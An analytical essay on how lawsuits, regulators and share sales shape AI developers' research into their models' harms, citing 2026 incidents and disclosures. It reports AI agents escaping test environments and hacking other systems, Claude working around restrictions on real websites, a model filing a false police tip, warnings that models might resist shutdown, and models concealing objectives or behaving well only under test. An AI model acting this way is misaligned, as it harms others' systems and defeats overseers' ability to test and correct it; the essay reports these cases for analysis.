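Developers have been more open about what their models do, including some alarming behavior. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

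Within days, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

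The FTC began its probe in the summer, so Anthropic's October report can't have started it. An executive who read only the headlines might still conclude that Anthropic had published a candid report and been punished for it. The European plans look more like a response to disclosure. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and its concern came from the incidents they had disclosed.

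Keeping quiet would also have been risky, because when an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company may find the evidence itself. The Philadelphia police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. A developer that wanted to avoid such criticism would monitor its models more closely.

The investigations could still discourage research in the long run. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare a developer's internal tests with its public assurances, as New Mexico did with Meta. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If the Commission rejects that argument, developers may decide that experimenting on a dangerous model carries legal risk even when no customer can use the model.

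After the incidents, Anthropic publicly announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company will learn less about how Claude behaves on the real internet as a result. But the suspension was a sensible way to protect other people's websites, and that explains the decision better than a wish to avoid knowledge does.

Neither company appears to have stopped disclosing risks since the FTC's subpoenas became public. On October 26 Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors its models might "resist shutdown" or gain access to other people's systems. However, the law requires a prospectus to describe the main risks, so it is a poor test of voluntary candour. Less than two months have passed, so nobody would yet notice the absence of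 any studies that developers decided not to start in October.

### Departures and withheld findings

The best evidence that an AI developer has held back unwelcome research involves studies of AI's effect on jobs. In December 2025, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic damage AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was struggling to do rigorous analysis while also acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI said it had expanded the team's work.

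This resembles what Meta's researchers described, but the likely motive is different. A worker who loses her job because her employer bought ChatGPT has no obvious claim against OpenAI, so the company had more to fear from politicians and the press than from lawsuits. The report also came out before the Meta verdicts, so the verdicts can't have caused the change.

Other departures are weaker evidence about research. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned the same year, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in their race to build superintelligence. But according to The State of AI, an industry newsletter, he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere and thought it was hard to protect while competitors kept moving. He objected to the pace of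 development and did not accuse the company of hiding or cancelling studies.

Several of Anthropic's current employees agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. Another researcher, Samuel Marks, said commercial pressure was one reason developers kept going. Anthropic evidently lets senior researchers discuss human extinction in public, at least when they speak for themselves, whereas Meta advised its researchers to avoid words like "illegal".

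Staff at AI companies may find it easier to be frank about extinction than about a user's breakdown. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but a note that Claude has encouraged a particular kind of delusion could help the next person who suffers from it to sue. Staff can therefore speak freely about the largest risks even at a company that is cautious about the ones most likely to reach a jury. Anthropic's published study of Claude conversations is some evidence that it has not been that cautious so far.

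Outside evaluators embedded in an AI company could notice if it dropped a worrying line of research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's detailed commentary on the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic is willing to have them. But much depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, and those who are there to test whether a model is dangerous might not examine how it affects lonely users.

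None of this is a documented case of an AI developer cancelling a study of harm to users because it feared a lawsuit. Such a case could exist without the public knowing. Meta's messages about lawyers and research became public years after the events, through whistleblowers and discovery, and most lawsuits against AI developers are at a much earlier stage.

### Why AI developers may keep testing

A developer can't build a good chatbot without testing how it behaves, because the tests that reveal dangerous answers also help engineers train the next version. Meta, by contrast, could run Instagram without knowing whether the app made teenagers unhappy. OpenAI used clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 responses to compare its models, and it has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the checks it runs before every release. If it stopped this testing, it would produce less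 evidence that could be used against it, but it would also lose a way to improve its product.

In the worked example, the app-maker would have run its survey, despite the penalty for knowing, if the survey had brought in more than $5 million. A test that improves a chatbot used by a billion people is probably worth far more than that to its developer. A two-year study of whether heavy users lose touch with their friends might be worth very little, particularly if the remedy is for people to use the chatbot less. The theory therefore predicts that developers will keep testing their models but do less to find out what happens to users, as the researchers quoted by CNBC feared. The AI laws in Europe and California encourage the same pattern because they focus on severe risks, not users' well-being.

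AI companies also have less to gain from not studying their products' harms, because chat logs can themselves be evidence. When someone confides in a chatbot, the logs record what she felt and how the chatbot replied, whether or not the company studies them, and her family's lawyers can read them to the jury. Instagram's records, by comparison, show what a girl looked at and for how long, but she may never have written down how it made her feel.

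Plaintiffs may be able to do the research themselves. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. If severe vulnerability were as common there as in Anthropic's study, such a sample would include about 67,000 conversations with severely vulnerable people. An expert witness could use them to examine how often ChatGPT responded badly. Judges may be less willing to order this in an injury case because the conversations are private. The transcripts also wouldn't show what happened to the users afterward.

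Selling shares gives developers another reason to investigate their models' harms. The State of AI points out that talking about catastrophe used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped it stand out from its rivals. In a prospectus, the company can be held liable for such statements, which could make its lawyers more careful about every claim. But a company can also be sued for hiding a serious known danger from investors. Securities law therefore discourages companies from concealing dangers they know about, though it does less to make them look for others.

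Liability may not encourage enough research into the worst risks. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi. That would cover only 13 percent of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such losses. Shavell argued that a firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Such a firm also has too little reason to find out about the harm.

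Developers may also come to know less about their models without choosing to. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If a future Claude behaves well only when it detects a test, Anthropic could run every test it has and still miss the danger. A court would then have to decide what reasonable testing would have revealed, and the plaintiff could point out that Anthropic had warned investors its tests might not be enough.
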